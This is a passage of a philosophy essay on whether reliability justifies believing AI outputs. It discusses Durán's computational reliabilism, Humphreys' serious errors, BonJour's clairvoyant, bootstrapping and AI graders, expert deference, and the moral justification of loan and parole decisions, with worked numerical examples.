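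Robustness analysis tests whether models built in different ways give the same result. Durán and Formanek cite a comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into areas connected by travel. They gave similar times for the epidemic's peak, although the second simulation infected 5 to 10% more of the population. Agreement like this is weaker evidence if the models share assumptions, and these two shared all their starting conditions. Yang and colleagues' comparisons of compilers had the same limitation.

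The other two sources are the track record of the techniques used in the simulation and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic, but they give it more weight in climate science, where there is too little data for thorough validation.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require explicit reasons for relying on these sources. A scientist who uses a verification method, for instance, must be able to say why she thinks it is reliable. Otherwise the whole simulation could depend on something faulty, such as a random number generator whose numbers are not random. Those reasons need support too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends. In practice it presumably ends with mathematics and measurements that nobody currently has a reason to doubt.

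### Why accuracy is not enough for Durán

In a chapter published in 2026, Durán extends the theory to machine learning and groups the indicators that an algorithm is reliable into three types. Technical performance covers the system's error rate and how well people have specified, coded, tested and maintained it. Scientific practice covers whether the system uses sound concepts and theories from the relevant field and whether the right experts helped to build it. Social assessment covers what happens when other people debate the outputs, try to replicate them and compare them with existing knowledge.

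BenevolentAI has all three. It uses a search method with a good record and draws on established knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. After Richardson's team proposed baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug could leave some patients, especially those with weak immune systems, vulnerable to other viruses, and the team accepted that limit. Durán considers technical performance and scientific practice necessary for reliability but not sufficient, even together.

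His main example of accuracy without reliability is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016. They trained and tested it on about 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 of the people in them had no criminal convictions, and the others had convictions or were wanted by the police. The network learned to classify the faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal" and scored 0.9540.

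Durán takes this to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time. But he also says that the score is an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, which is not a percentage of correct answers. The classifier gives each face a number, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "criminal" face gets a higher number than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. The number of faces it labels correctly depends on the cut-off its makers choose. Suppose every "criminal" face got 0.4, every other face got 0.3, and the cut-off was 0.5. The AUC would be a perfect 1, but the network would label everyone "non-criminal" and be right about only 61% of the photographs (1,120 of 1,850).

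Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels to check that it had not simply memorised its training photographs. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as a coin toss. This suggests that the network had originally found a real difference between the two groups of photographs, but it does not show what that difference was. Wu and Zhang tried to allow for lighting, angle and clothing, but any other difference in how people had taken or collected the two sets could still have produced the same result.

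Durán objects that nothing in the network is connected to what people know about crime. What counts as a crime depends on the law, and the causes of crime are social, economic and psychological, but the network uses only features such as the distance between a person's eyes. He compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. Because the network lacks the indicators of scientific practice, he concludes that it is unreliable and that its outputs do not justify believing that anyone is a criminal.

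He is surely right about the network, but his reason is open to question. Someone who used Ptolemy's tables to find Mars in the night sky had a fairly reliable method, even though the theory behind it was false. Wu and Zhang's network had no such success at the task they claimed it could do. Its labels recorded whether people had convictions or were wanted, not whether they had committed a crime. And about 40% of the people in the photographs were "criminals", far more than in an ordinary crowd. Suppose the network labelled 90% of each group correctly, and someone used it on 10,000 people of whom 100 were criminals. It would correctly flag 90 criminals and wrongly flag 990 other people, so only one in twelve of the people it flagged would be a criminal. We can therefore reject the network because it wasn't shown to identify criminals reliably among ordinary people, without requiring algorithms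 to contain theories of crime.

The same questions help with another of Durán's examples, a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating fitted the data, because hospitals treat such patients more aggressively and so fewer of them die. Durán uses the case to show that a system can have good technical and scientific indicators and still seem unreliable to doctors. But the network was reliable for one task, predicting who would die under the usual care, and unreliable for another, identifying who needed that care.

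Durán's indicators are still useful as evidence. If a system draws on sound theory, there is more reason to expect it to succeed in untested cases, which a track record alone can't show. It is less clear that all the indicators help to make a system reliable. If scientists debate one copy of a program for years while another sits unnoticed on a company's server, the two copies still give the same outputs, so they are equally likely to be right. The debate gives people better reasons to trust the program, but it doesn't make the program more reliable unless it leads someone to change the code.

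### One grave error

In a 2020 talk that Durán discusses, Humphreys argued that reliability depends on how serious a system's errors are as well as how many it makes. Suppose a forensic program has matched faces to suspects for years without a mistake, and then identifies the wrong person. One error in thousands barely changes its success rate, so anyone who judges reliability by frequency must still call the program reliable. Humphreys thinks a serious enough error can justify no longer calling it reliable, however rare the error is. He calls such errors "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

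Durán illustrates the problem with the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds into its flight in 1996. Software in the guidance system tried to convert a 64-bit number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. The number was too large, so the conversion failed, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking whether it suited the new rocket's flight.

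This example supports Humphreys less than it appears to. The same software on the same flight path would have failed every time, so the error was not rare in the relevant sense. The software's good record came mostly from a different rocket. If reliability is a propensity, the accident revealed that the software had never been reliable for Ariane 5.

The forensic program is a better test, and the seriousness of its mistake could matter in two ways. A serious error can be evidence that a system works in the wrong way. Durán mentions a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the picture. A single mistake like that suggests that the classifier has not learned to recognise wolves at all, whereas a mistake about a blurred photograph suggests very little. Reliabilists can accept this, because the mistake is evidence about what the classifier will do in other cases.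 A serious error can also do great harm, as when a false match sends an innocent person to prison. That harm is a good reason to demand more evidence before acting on a match, but it does not make the next match any less likely to be correct. Humphreys meant his objection to be about knowledge as well as harm, but according to Durán, Humphreys gave no test for telling a serious error from an ordinary one.

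### Durán's reply

Durán accepts that Humphreys has found a real problem. He responds by adding conditions for deciding when a serious error should change people's view of a system.

Some serious errors are accidents. A stray electrical disturbance might flip a bit in the computer's memory. Durán says the user has then had "epistemic bad luck" and may still regard the system as reliable. To check whether an error was an accident, she should run the system again under similar conditions. If the same error comes back, it is very unlikely to be an accident. But an error that does not come back may not be an accident either. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 1% of the time. A user who gets that answer and asks again has a 99% chance of not seeing the error, and she may put it down to bad luck. But out of every 10,000 people who ask the question, about 100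 will get the dangerous answer. Such errors are part of the system's propensity, so users should count them when judging its reliability.

It is not always possible to run a system again, as one of the paper's reviewers pointed out about the Ariane 5 rocket. Durán replies that Ariane 5 is better understood as a case in which people relied on the wrong indicator.

Other errors occur because conditions have changed. A face recognition system that was reliable before the COVID-19 pandemic might misidentify travellers wearing masks. Durán's second condition is that an indicator supports a system's reliability in a new setting only if the methods behind the indicator also work there. When those methods don't work, people should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone improves the system. They need not abandon it altogether, just as someone who can't identify a barn in fog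 can still trust her eyesight on clear days.

People may also have been using an indicator that was wrong from the start, as Durán thinks Wu and Zhang did. For such cases he proposes an "anti-defeat clause". A person may keep relying on an indicator unless she has access to a better one that would lead her to give up her belief in the output. She has to take any such indicator into account and adopt it if it proves better. Someone who judges the face classifier by its accuracy should stop once she learns that a sound measure of criminality would leave out facial features and draw on research on the causes of crime. To prevent an endless series of replacements, Durán adds that no further indicator may undermine the new one.

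Finally, an indicator may be missing because nobody realised that it was needed. NarxCare, a system that assesses patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn as a drug user who was shopping around for prescriptions. Her pets' medicines were listed under her name, and nobody had allowed for that. Durán would give social assessment extra weight here. In his view, the relevant community should examine critical outputs, in this case by checking Kathryn's medical history, and may overrule earlier judgements of the system's reliability. He does not want people to check every output, since that would leave little point in using the system.

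Durán also doubts that a single serious error should always count against the whole system. Baricitinib can be dangerous for patients with weak immune systems, but he thinks BenevolentAI is still reliable for everyone else. He suspects that Humphreys is asking for more certainty than any theory of justification could provide.

### Is it still reliabilism?

A reliabilist can easily accept the condition about changed circumstances, which says that evidence of reliability supports trust only in the domain it came from. Running a system again is also only a way to gather evidence about how it tends to behave, though two runs are too few.

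Durán's anti-defeat clause has a precedent in Goldman, who strengthened his own theory by requiring that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led her to drop the belief. But Goldman's condition concerns which processes are in fact reliable, while Durán's depends on which indicators are available to the believer and how she evaluates them. Durán also requires scientists to give reasons for trusting their verification methods. Together, the two requirements make justification depend partly on the believer's own perspective. Critics of reliabilism, including Ramón Alvarado in the same volume, may well ask why Durán still calls the theory externalist.

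Allowing a community to overrule other indicators is a bigger change, which Durán describes as a partial return to a human-centred epistemology. It could still be reliabilist if the community's reviews usually catch mistakes, because the system and its reviewers would together form the reliable process. But then people would be justified in believing critical outputs only after someone had reviewed them, and reliabilism is supposed to show that such review is unnecessary. If the reviews are not reliable, the community's approval can't justify anything. Expert communities can be wrong for a long time, as surgeons were when they approved of radical mastectomy for decades.

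Anyone who holds that reliability must be demonstrated for a particular domain has a simpler reply to Humphreys. Nobody had shown that NarxCare was reliable for people whose pets' prescriptions were listed under their own names, so its record gave doctors no justification for believing its assessment of Kathryn. This reply doesn't require a community with the power to overrule the evidence. But it would not have helped Kathryn's doctors much, because nobody had thought to treat pet owners as a separate group until the system got one of them wrong.

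## The case that the believer needs reasons

A system can be reliable before anyone has shown that it is. Suppose a phone app that assesses photographs of moles is right 98% of the time, but its makers have published no test results and nobody else has tested it. A woman downloads the app, photographs a mole on her arm and believes the verdict "benign". On the simplest version of process reliabilism, her belief is justified, because accepting this app's verdicts is a reliable way to form beliefs about moles. Internalists disagree, since for all she knows the app picks its verdicts at random.

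### Norman and Truetemp

The philosopher Laurence BonJour made this objection in 1980 with a story about a clairvoyant called Norman, which *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) retells. Norman's clairvoyant hunches are always correct, but he has never checked them and has no evidence that he does or doesn't have this power. One day he has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it.

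BonJour argues that Norman's belief about the president is unjustified whether or not he believes that he is clairvoyant. If he does, he is irrational, because he has no reason to think that he has this power or even that anyone could have it. If he does not, then as far as he knows he has no way of finding out where the president is, and he ought to dismiss the idea as a hunch. The woman with the app is in much the same position. If she believes that the app is accurate, she has no grounds for thinking so, and if she has no view about its accuracy, it is hard to see why she believes its verdict.

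In Keith Lehrer's 1990 example, a surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a patient, Mr Truetemp. The device has an accurate thermometer and a small computer that puts thoughts about the temperature into his mind. Truetemp finds himself thinking it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he believes it without checking. Beddor points out that the belief's precision makes it look especially unreasonable. People can't normally tell the temperature to a fraction of a degree, and Truetemp has no reason to think he is different. A nurse could be in a similar position if, after an update, her hospital's software began displaying the exact hour at which each patient would be fit to go home. The model behind the figures might be excellent, but if nobody had told her about it, she would have no reason to think anyone could predict this so precisely.

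Some externalists accept that Norman and Truetemp are justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* suggests that it is easier to say they have knowledge than to say they have justified beliefs, because justification seems to rule out believing something blindly.

### What "demonstrated" concedes

Someone who requires reliability to be demonstrated agrees with BonJour that Norman should not believe his hunch. She therefore concedes that the bare fact of reliability is not enough, without conceding that anyone needs to know how the process works. If Norman had written down 500 hunches, checked them against the newspapers and found them accurate, he would have good evidence for the next one, even if he had no idea how clairvoyance works.

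A theory meant to guide people's decisions can hardly avoid this concession. As Schmidt and Blatt point out, people deciding whether to use a real machine can rely only on their own evidence.

Internalists may reply that the evidence alone then provides the justification. Suppose a doctor reads a validation study of a diagnostic system in a good journal, but the system is unreliable and somebody has forged the data too skilfully for any reader to notice. Many people would say she is still justified in believing its diagnoses, for the same reason that they think the victim of a deceiving demon is justified in believing her eyes. Philosophers call the demon case the new evil demon problem, and they regard it as a serious objection to the view that justification requires reliability.

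According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman in 1988 called a belief strongly justified if it comes from a reliable process, and weakly justified if it comes from a process that the believer's community considers reliable, so that nobody could blame her for using it. Norman's belief is strongly but not weakly justified, and the deceived doctor's is weakly but not strongly justified. Demonstrated reliability requires something like both, because it means that a system is reliable and that there is adequate evidence of this. The doctor can't tell that the system is unreliable, so we can't criticise her for relying on it. But its reliability had not been demonstrated, and her patients have good reason to care about that.

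### How reliabilists reply

The philosopher Jack Lyons traces the problem to the odd origins of the two men's powers. He holds that a belief that does not rest on other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a system that the person developed through some combination of learning and innate constraints. Truetemp's implant fails this test. Any AI system plugged into someone's head would fail it too, however well the person had tested it, so the reply is unattractive to anyone who wants to defend relying on machines. Beddor also mentions people who have had cataract surgery without knowing it. An artificial lens has improved their eyesight, and they still seem to be justified in believing what they see.

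Goldman replies by appealing to his condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led her to drop the belief. This works well for a clairvoyant who has read good scientific evidence that clairvoyance does not exist, since she would have dropped her belief if she had reasoned from that evidence. BonJour stipulated that Norman has no such evidence, but Goldman answered in 1986 that this is hard to imagine. An adult who really was clairvoyant would surely have noticed by now that he kept having unexplained beliefs that turned out to be true. Norman has noticed no such pattern, so he has reason to think that he is not clairvoyant.

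Beddor tests this diagnosis by imagining Norman as a baby. Norman lies in his crib, sees his mother, hears the dog and believes by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. He has not lived long enough for the lack of evidence to count against him, and Beddor is inclined to think his belief is justified.

A lack of evidence counts more heavily against an AI system when a good system would probably have produced some by now. Companies like to publicise good results, so if a diagnostic app has been on sale for three years and nobody has published a test of it, that is a reason to doubt it. The lack of a published test means very little if the app was released yesterday.

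Goldman's condition also has problems. In one of Beddor's examples, a gallery visitor called Dina sees a sculpture that looks red. Steph, who works there, tells her that it is white but lit by red lights. Then Cora, the curator, tells her that Steph is thinking of a different exhibit. Dina should now go back to believing that the sculpture is red. But believing Steph is still a reliable process available to her, and it would lead her to drop that belief. Goldman's condition therefore wrongly implies that she is not justified in holding it.

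### Combining reliability with evidence

Beddor's solution is to combine reliabilism with evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if the believer's total evidence supports it. Simply requiring both reliability and evidence would leave it unclear what "support" means. It is not enough for the evidence to make the belief objectively likely to be true. Suppose a trainee doctor sees symptoms that only one disease can cause, but he has never learned of the connection. The symptoms make the disease almost certain, yet they give him no justification for diagnosing it. Similarly, an AI system's output may be an excellent sign of the truth without the user having any idea that it is.

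Beddor explains evidence in terms of reliability. Under what he calls Reasons Reliabilism, an experience gives someone an initial reason to believe something if a reliable process available to her would take her from that experience to that belief. Other reasons can defeat this one by suggesting either that the belief is false or that her reason for it is not a good sign of the truth.

To work out which reasons survive, Beddor borrows a procedure from the philosopher John Pollock. Every reason is "in" at level 0. At each later level, a reason is in if no reason that was in at the level before defeats it, and otherwise it is "out". A reason survives if it is in at some level and at every level after that. For Dina, the result is:

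| Level | Seeing a red sculpture | Steph's statement | Cora's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | in | in |
| 1 | out | out | in |
| 2 and above | in | out | in |

At level 1, Steph's statement defeats what Dina sees, and Cora's statement defeats Steph's. At level 2, Steph's statement no longer defeats what Dina sees, so Dina is justified in believing that the sculpture is red.

The mole app fits the same pattern. Because the app is accurate, its verdict gives the woman an initial reason to believe that her mole is benign. But she presumably knows that many health apps are poor, which gives her reason to doubt that the verdict is a good sign of the truth, so she is not justified in believing it. If she then reads a sound validation study of this app, the study defeats her doubt and restores her reason to believe the verdict. On this account, demonstrating a system's reliability removes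 a reasonable doubt that would otherwise prevent its outputs from justifying belief.

Beddor and the internalists still disagree about people who have no such doubt. A small child who asks an accurate voice assistant how far away the moon is, and has never heard of a computer making a mistake, is much like the baby Norman. On Beddor's theory the child's belief can be justified, while an internalist would say that the child needs a reason to trust the assistant. This disagreement hardly matters for adults, because almost everyone who uses AI knows that it makes mistakes, and on both views they therefore need evidence that a system is reliable before they believe it.

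Beddor also develops a version for degrees of belief. If it rains, someone who was 70% confident of rain was closer to the truth than someone who was 20% confident, so a process can be reliable in the sense that it tends to produce accurate degrees of belief. The philosophers Briggs and Pettigrew have proved, on certain assumptions about how to measure accuracy, that for any plan for revising beliefs that breaks the standard rule of probability, some plan that follows the rule is more accurate whatever the world turns out to be like. Ignoring relevant evidence therefore seems less reliable than taking it into account. One of the assumptions is open to dispute, as Beddor concedes, and nobody can follow the rule perfectly. He suggests that a belief may be justified only if the person used the most reliable process available to her. This standard would demand a lot of AI users. If a doctor could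 easily improve her accuracy by combining a system's diagnosis with what she knows of the patient's history, she would not be justified in relying on the diagnosis alone, however good the system was.

### Bootstrapping

Evidence that a system is reliable must come from outside the system. Jonathan Vogel showed why in 2000 with the case of a driver called Roxanne, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, although she has no reason to think it is reliable. When it reads "full", for example, she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, so she concludes that the gauge was right that time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is generally reliable.

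The gauge happens to be accurate, and Roxanne's eyesight and reasoning are fine, so every step in her procedure is reliable. Simple reliabilism therefore implies that she is justified in believing the gauge is reliable, although she has never compared it with anything else. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

One explanation of what goes wrong is that Roxanne's investigation could never have counted against the gauge. If it had been stuck on "full" for a year, she would have recorded a year of successes. Jonathan Weisberg offers another explanation in terms of probability. Let R be all the gauge's readings, T her beliefs about how much fuel was in the tank each time, and C the conclusion that the gauge is reliable. Weisberg's diagnosis is that bootstrapping occurs when someone infers T from R and then C from T, even though

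P(C | T) > P(C | R).

Someone who knew independently how much fuel was in the tank could better judge whether the gauge is accurate than someone who knew only its readings. Roxanne has only the readings, but she reasons as if she had looked in the tank.

The problem affects reliabilism and any other theory on which people can learn from a source without first having reason to think it reliable. Theories that never allow this risk implying that nobody knows anything, since people had to trust their eyes before they could check anything. But this doesn't justify trusting an untested AI system, because people usually have other ways to find out whether it is right.

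The lesson matters for AI because developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, which is much cheaper than paying experts. In the extreme case, a developer would use a model's own answers as the answer key and find that it scored 100%, as Roxanne would. It is better to have the model grade its answers in a separate conversation, because it might reject some of them. At least one of its two judgements must then be wrong, so the test can reveal that a model is unreliable. It is much worse at showing that a model is reliable, because the grader may share the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

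Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The grader accepts all 800, but it also accepts 150 of the 200 wrong answers because it shares the false beliefs that led to them. The developer would report an accuracy of 95% when the true figure was 80%. Using a different company's model as the grader may reduce the overlap, but two models trained on much the same text can easily share a misconception. As in the comparisons of compilers, shared mistakes would go unnoticed, so anyone who relies on an AI grader needs evidence that its mistakes are independent of the model's.

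She can get it by asking experts to mark a random sample of the same answers and counting how often the grader disagrees with them. This gives the grader a track record of its own. A second AI system could do the marking instead, but somebody would need evidence that the second system was reliable, and adding a third would only postpone the problem. Eventually the evidence has to come from something other than an AI grader, such as a laboratory measurement, a program that runs correctly or a person who knows the answer.

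### Whether people can ignore what is inside

So far, the reasons a user needs could all come from testing a system's outputs. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) doubts that such reasons are enough and sets out three challenges to Durán and Formanek's theory.

One challenge concerns the transmission of warrant, meaning whatever entitles people to rely on something. Durán's indicators include good methods and competent experts, and people may be entitled to trust those. But it takes a further argument to show that they are therefore entitled to trust the system, since a first-rate programmer can write a faulty program. Another challenge is that users of an opaque system may not know how its errors arise, which makes it difficult to judge the rest of its work from its failures.

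The most far-reaching challenge is that an artefact's reliability depends on its internal features. Schmidt and Blatt agree at least in part. Citing Alvarado, they argue that people need some basic information about a system's inner workings to have some idea of what errors are possible and where they might come from. The radiation map on their rescue robot, for example, is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so it may not work in a laboratory where someone has spilled a radioactive liquid. A police officer who knew this would be better prepared for the spill than one who knew only that the map had passed 1,000 tests with solid objects.

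A machine's reliability depends on what is inside it, but people can sometimes assess that reliability without looking inside, as Regehr did with the AI-written compiler. Knowledge of the inside is most useful for predicting what a system will do in cases unlike those in the tests, as with the chocolate-sauce classifier. This knowledge doesn't always need to be very detailed. The officer only has to know what the map's designers had in mind, not how the software processes each reading. For a neural network, the equivalent is knowing what data its makers trained it on and what they built it to do. That is much easier to find out than what its weights represent, though researchers are making progress on interpreting the weights too.

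### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Scientists often rely on things they could not check for themselves. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that they can be justified in relying on deep learning but argues that none of the familiar justifications for such reliance fits it.

Duede does not think a track record is enough. The record of deep learning in general is weak evidence, partly because nobody knows how many failed models researchers have thrown away. A particular model's test results are more informative, but two models with equally good results can behave very differently in use. Scientists usually can't see enough of how a model works to tell which will fail.

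Scientists have more than a track record to justify trusting an instrument. A Geiger counter works because a radioactive particle passing through its tube knocks an electron loose from the gas. The tube's electric field makes that electron knock others loose, producing a charge large enough to detect. Under the right conditions, this has to happen. Scientists don't need to understand the process if they have good reason to think it connects the instrument to the world. Seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't explain how their lenses magnified things, but they could find out under what conditions their telescopes worked. Scientists trust a computer simulation, which has no direct physical connection to what it simulates, because they know which equations it solves and can justify the methods it uses to solve them. A neural network also has no direct physical connection to what its output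 is about, and although scientists know exactly what arithmetic it performs, they don't know what principles, if any, that arithmetic implements.

Experts have reasons for what they say. A physicist may be unable to follow a mathematician's proof of a theorem, but if she knows that the mathematician is respected and that reviewers have checked the proof, she has good grounds for thinking that somebody has inspected the reasons for the theorem. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who says that "the chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere", and that it must end with a person who has the evidence. Duede argues that even if a neural network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could inspect them, so the chain would not end with such a person.

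Reliabilists can answer that some experts don't have such reasons either. The stock example is the chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones but can't say how. A hatchery can check her work by waiting for some of the chicks to grow up, and can then rely on her without anyone learning what she notices. The hatchery's reasons for trusting her end with evidence about how often she is right. If that is good enough for a person, Duede needs to explain why it is not good enough for a network. The best explanation is probably his point that models that do equally well in tests can perform differently in use. Next year's chicks will look much like this year's, but a network may receive inputs that nobody thought to test.

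AI has also changed since 2022, and language models now write proofs that mathematicians can check line by line or verify with a proof checker. A proof that passes is good evidence for the theorem, whatever went on inside the model. Duede already accepted that opacity doesn't matter when scientists can verify an output independently. The argument is stronger against a network that only labels a scan "malignant", because the network gives no reasons that anyone could inspect.

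### Who must hold the reasons

Durán and Formanek describe a computer process as reliable or unreliable. Schmidt and Blatt argue that this leaves out the user, whose belief depends on how she interprets the output as well as on what the computer does. The rescue robot's screen might label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer could take this to mean that the object is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knew the system's limits would be more careful. The same output could then be part of an unreliable process for the first user and a reliable one for the second.

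Suppose the robot labels 1,000 objects as doors. It is right about 99% of the 900 it sees clearly, and about half of the 100 it sees through smoke. An officer who believes every label will have 941 true beliefs and 59 false ones. An officer who knows about the smoke, and ignores the labels when there is any, will have 891 true beliefs and nine false ones. The robot is equally accurate in both cases, but 1% of the second officer's beliefs are false, compared with almost 6% of the first's. Schmidt and Blatt accept that the computer's own reliability is worth measuring, but deny that measuring it settles whether a given person's beliefs are justified.

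They argue that the combination must be more reliable when more is at stake, and use a well-known example about a bank. On a Friday afternoon you see a long queue and decide to come back on Saturday, because you remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would mean a small fine, it seems natural to say that you know the bank will be open, but if it would be disastrous, you don't seem to know until you have checked the opening hours. Philosophers call the idea that practical stakes affect knowledge or justification "pragmatic encroachment". If it is correct, a system for exploring bomb laboratories must meet a higher standard than one that recommends films, and its users need more thorough evidence that it does. Users may also need to look separately at false alarms, missed dangers and errors about different social groups.

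Many philosophers reject pragmatic encroachment. They would say the evidence about the bank is equally good in both cases, and high stakes only make it unwise to act on it. The dispute makes less difference to users of AI than it might seem, because both sides agree that the officer should not walk into a room on evidence that would be good enough for choosing a film. They disagree about whether she is justified in believing the room is safe while she waits for better evidence.

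Most people can't gather such evidence themselves, and Schmidt and Blatt think these people must rely on certifiers. Certifiers are institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and are themselves monitored by other experts. To assess a system properly, they need what Schmidt and Blatt call a "construction model", which describes the main components and how they work together, the problems the developers expect in particular uses, and what the developers have done about them. This is far less than full transparency, but it still requires some knowledge of what is inside the system. Certifiers may also need to run something like a clinical trial. Because reliability is a property of the user and the system together, they must assess the users' training too. Officers who use the radiation map, for example, have to learn that it can miss radiation from a liquid or gas, and that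 gamma rays can mask alpha and beta rays.

This arrangement largely satisfies the internalist. The officer needs to know that a competent body has certified the robot for this sort of job, and that knowledge is a reason of her own, even if she doesn't know how anyone tested the robot. If nobody had told her about the certificate, she would be like Truetemp, whose surgeon had excellent evidence that the implant worked. She also needs some reason to trust the certifier. Schmidt and Blatt think that people in liberal democracies usually have one, because journalists, scientists and others are free to expose a certifier that does its job badly. That is plausible for aircraft, where investigators look into every crash, but less so for a new kind of AI system, because a certifier needs time to build up a track record.

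### When to defer

Even a user with good reasons to trust a system must decide what to do with her own opinion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that when a system is reliably better than she is, its output should replace her own reasons instead of being added to them. The argument for this view compares their track records. Suppose a system is right about 95% of scans and a doctor about 85%, and their mistakes are independent. In 10,000 yes-or-no cases, they will disagree 1,850 times, and the system will be right in 1,425 of those. If all the doctor knows is that they disagree, she should accept the system's answer every time.

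But doctors often know more than that. The system will be wrong in the other 425 disagreements, and the doctor may recognise some of these errors, perhaps because the patient has had an operation that the system has no record of. She could not do so if she had discarded her own reasons. Lange adds that people may find an AI system's errors harder to notice than a human expert's, because the system shows no hesitation and its reasoning is hidden.

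Lange therefore proposes that users treat an AI system's output as one reason among others. In practice, they should defer to a system of proven superiority unless one of four conditions applies:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human expert or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees.
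- The user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not take into account.

When none of these applies, the user defers, so Lange's rule differs from the view he rejects only in exceptional cases. Lange asks more of the individual user than Schmidt and Blatt do. She has to know where the system's validated domain ends, which a certifier could tell her. The last condition is also risky for people without expertise, because someone who dislikes a diagnosis can nearly always think of something the system might have overlooked.

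Lange thought in 2025 that few systems would easily qualify for this kind of deference. Besides accuracy, he requires continuing checks on the system and some way for users to find out when one of the exceptions applies. He considered narrow medical imaging systems, which have undergone rigorous clinical validation, among the closest to qualifying.

He also expects his conditions to keep experts from losing their skills, since they must stay alert for reasons not to defer. How well this works will depend on how often such reasons arise. If a radiologist finds such a reason in only one of every thousand scans, looking for them may not give her enough practice at reading scans to recognise one.

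## The case that moral justification and trust need more than accuracy

A radiologist or police officer who uses an AI system mainly wants to know whether its output is true. The person the output is about may want more. If a bank turns someone down for a loan, she may want to know why, and who can change the decision, however accurate the bank's system is.

### From birds to borrowers

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output. They borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which an expert bird-watcher and a novice both see a bird and correctly believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified. The expert matches what she sees against her memory of many birds, but she couldn't say exactly how she does it. A neural network trained on millions of photographs of birds is in much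 the same position, and may be right more often than she is. So Smart and colleagues think that demands for an explanation are probably misplaced if the aim is to find out whether an output is worth believing.

Smart and colleagues think that some decisions about people are different. Their examples include credit scoring and COMPAS, a program that gives prisoners a risk score, which officials use in deciding whether to release them. When humans make such decisions in law, medicine or banking, there are usually institutions that let the people affected challenge the decision and that hold someone responsible for it. Smart and colleagues think moral justification requires both of these, and also that new information can overturn the decision. A model meets none of these requirements by itself. For example, a prisoner can't tell COMPAS about extenuating circumstances. They therefore want a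 "wrapper" of human procedures around the model, which people have designed and tested to meet all the requirements.

"I'm an expert" is a good enough answer from a bird-watcher identifying a flycatcher, because the bird has no stake in what anyone calls it. It would be a poor answer from a loan officer who relied on unexplained but usually correct hunches about who would repay. The demand for reasons would apply to her as much as to a neural network, so it does not depend on anything specific to machines.

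Smart and colleagues also object that a model offers only statistics. It might correctly predict how many of 10,000 similar prisoners the police will arrest again, but it can't explain why one in particular is likely to be arrested. This is a weaker argument, since an experienced judge also generalises from past cases. They make a better point in passing when they note that COMPAS predicts who will be arrested again, not who will commit another crime. But that is a doubt about whether the program is reliable for the task, and a reliabilist would share it.

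### What 95% leaves out

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank for loans, and 8,000 of them would repay. The bank's system is right about 95% of those who would repay and 95% of those who wouldn't. It refuses 1,900 people who would have defaulted and 400 who would have repaid, so more than one in six refusals is a mistake. One of the 400 is a woman whose credit file includes an unpaid debt of €3,000 that belongs to someone else with the same name.

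The system's accuracy gives the bank's staff good reason to think that any given refusal was right, and no reason to review hers. If they rerun the system, it will refuse her again. But if they tell her that she was refused because of the debt, she can reply that it isn't hers. She knows many things about her own life that the bank doesn't, but she can't know which of them are relevant until somebody tells her why she was refused.

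Appeals like hers can make the bank more accurate. If reviewers reversed 300 of the 400 wrongful refusals and mistakenly reversed 100 of the correct ones, the bank would be right about 97% of applicants instead of 95%. Appeals would also reveal wrongful refusals that the bank might otherwise never notice, since its records show which loans went bad but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

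An explanation may also reveal that a decision depended on a legally prohibited factor, such as the applicant's ethnic origin. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a method that measures how much each input influences a model's output. Its inventors tried it on "Mr X", a 23-year-old man from Vietnam whom a model had classified as having a low income despite his $14,000 in capital gains. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, so it was natural to suspect that his origin had counted against him. The analysis attributed the result mainly to his marital status, family relationships and education.

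That would reassure Mr X only up to a point, because a model can disadvantage an ethnic group without using ethnicity as an input. Postcodes, for instance, may predict ethnicity well enough. Error rates for each group sometimes reveal more than an explanation of any single decision. If 800 of the bank's 8,000 good applicants belong to a minority, and they receive 200 of the 400 wrongful refusals, the system wrongly refuses 25% of the good minority applicants and under 3% of the others, even though its overall accuracy is still 95%. The bank could discover this only by lending to some of the people its system rejects and seeing who repays.

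Somebody also has to answer for the errors. If the bank knew the system's accuracy when buying it, the bank also knew that the system would turn away hundreds of good applicants, and decided that this was acceptable. Software can't defend that decision, pay compensation or apologise. Smart and colleagues point out that humans are the only moral agents involved, so the responsibility remains with them.

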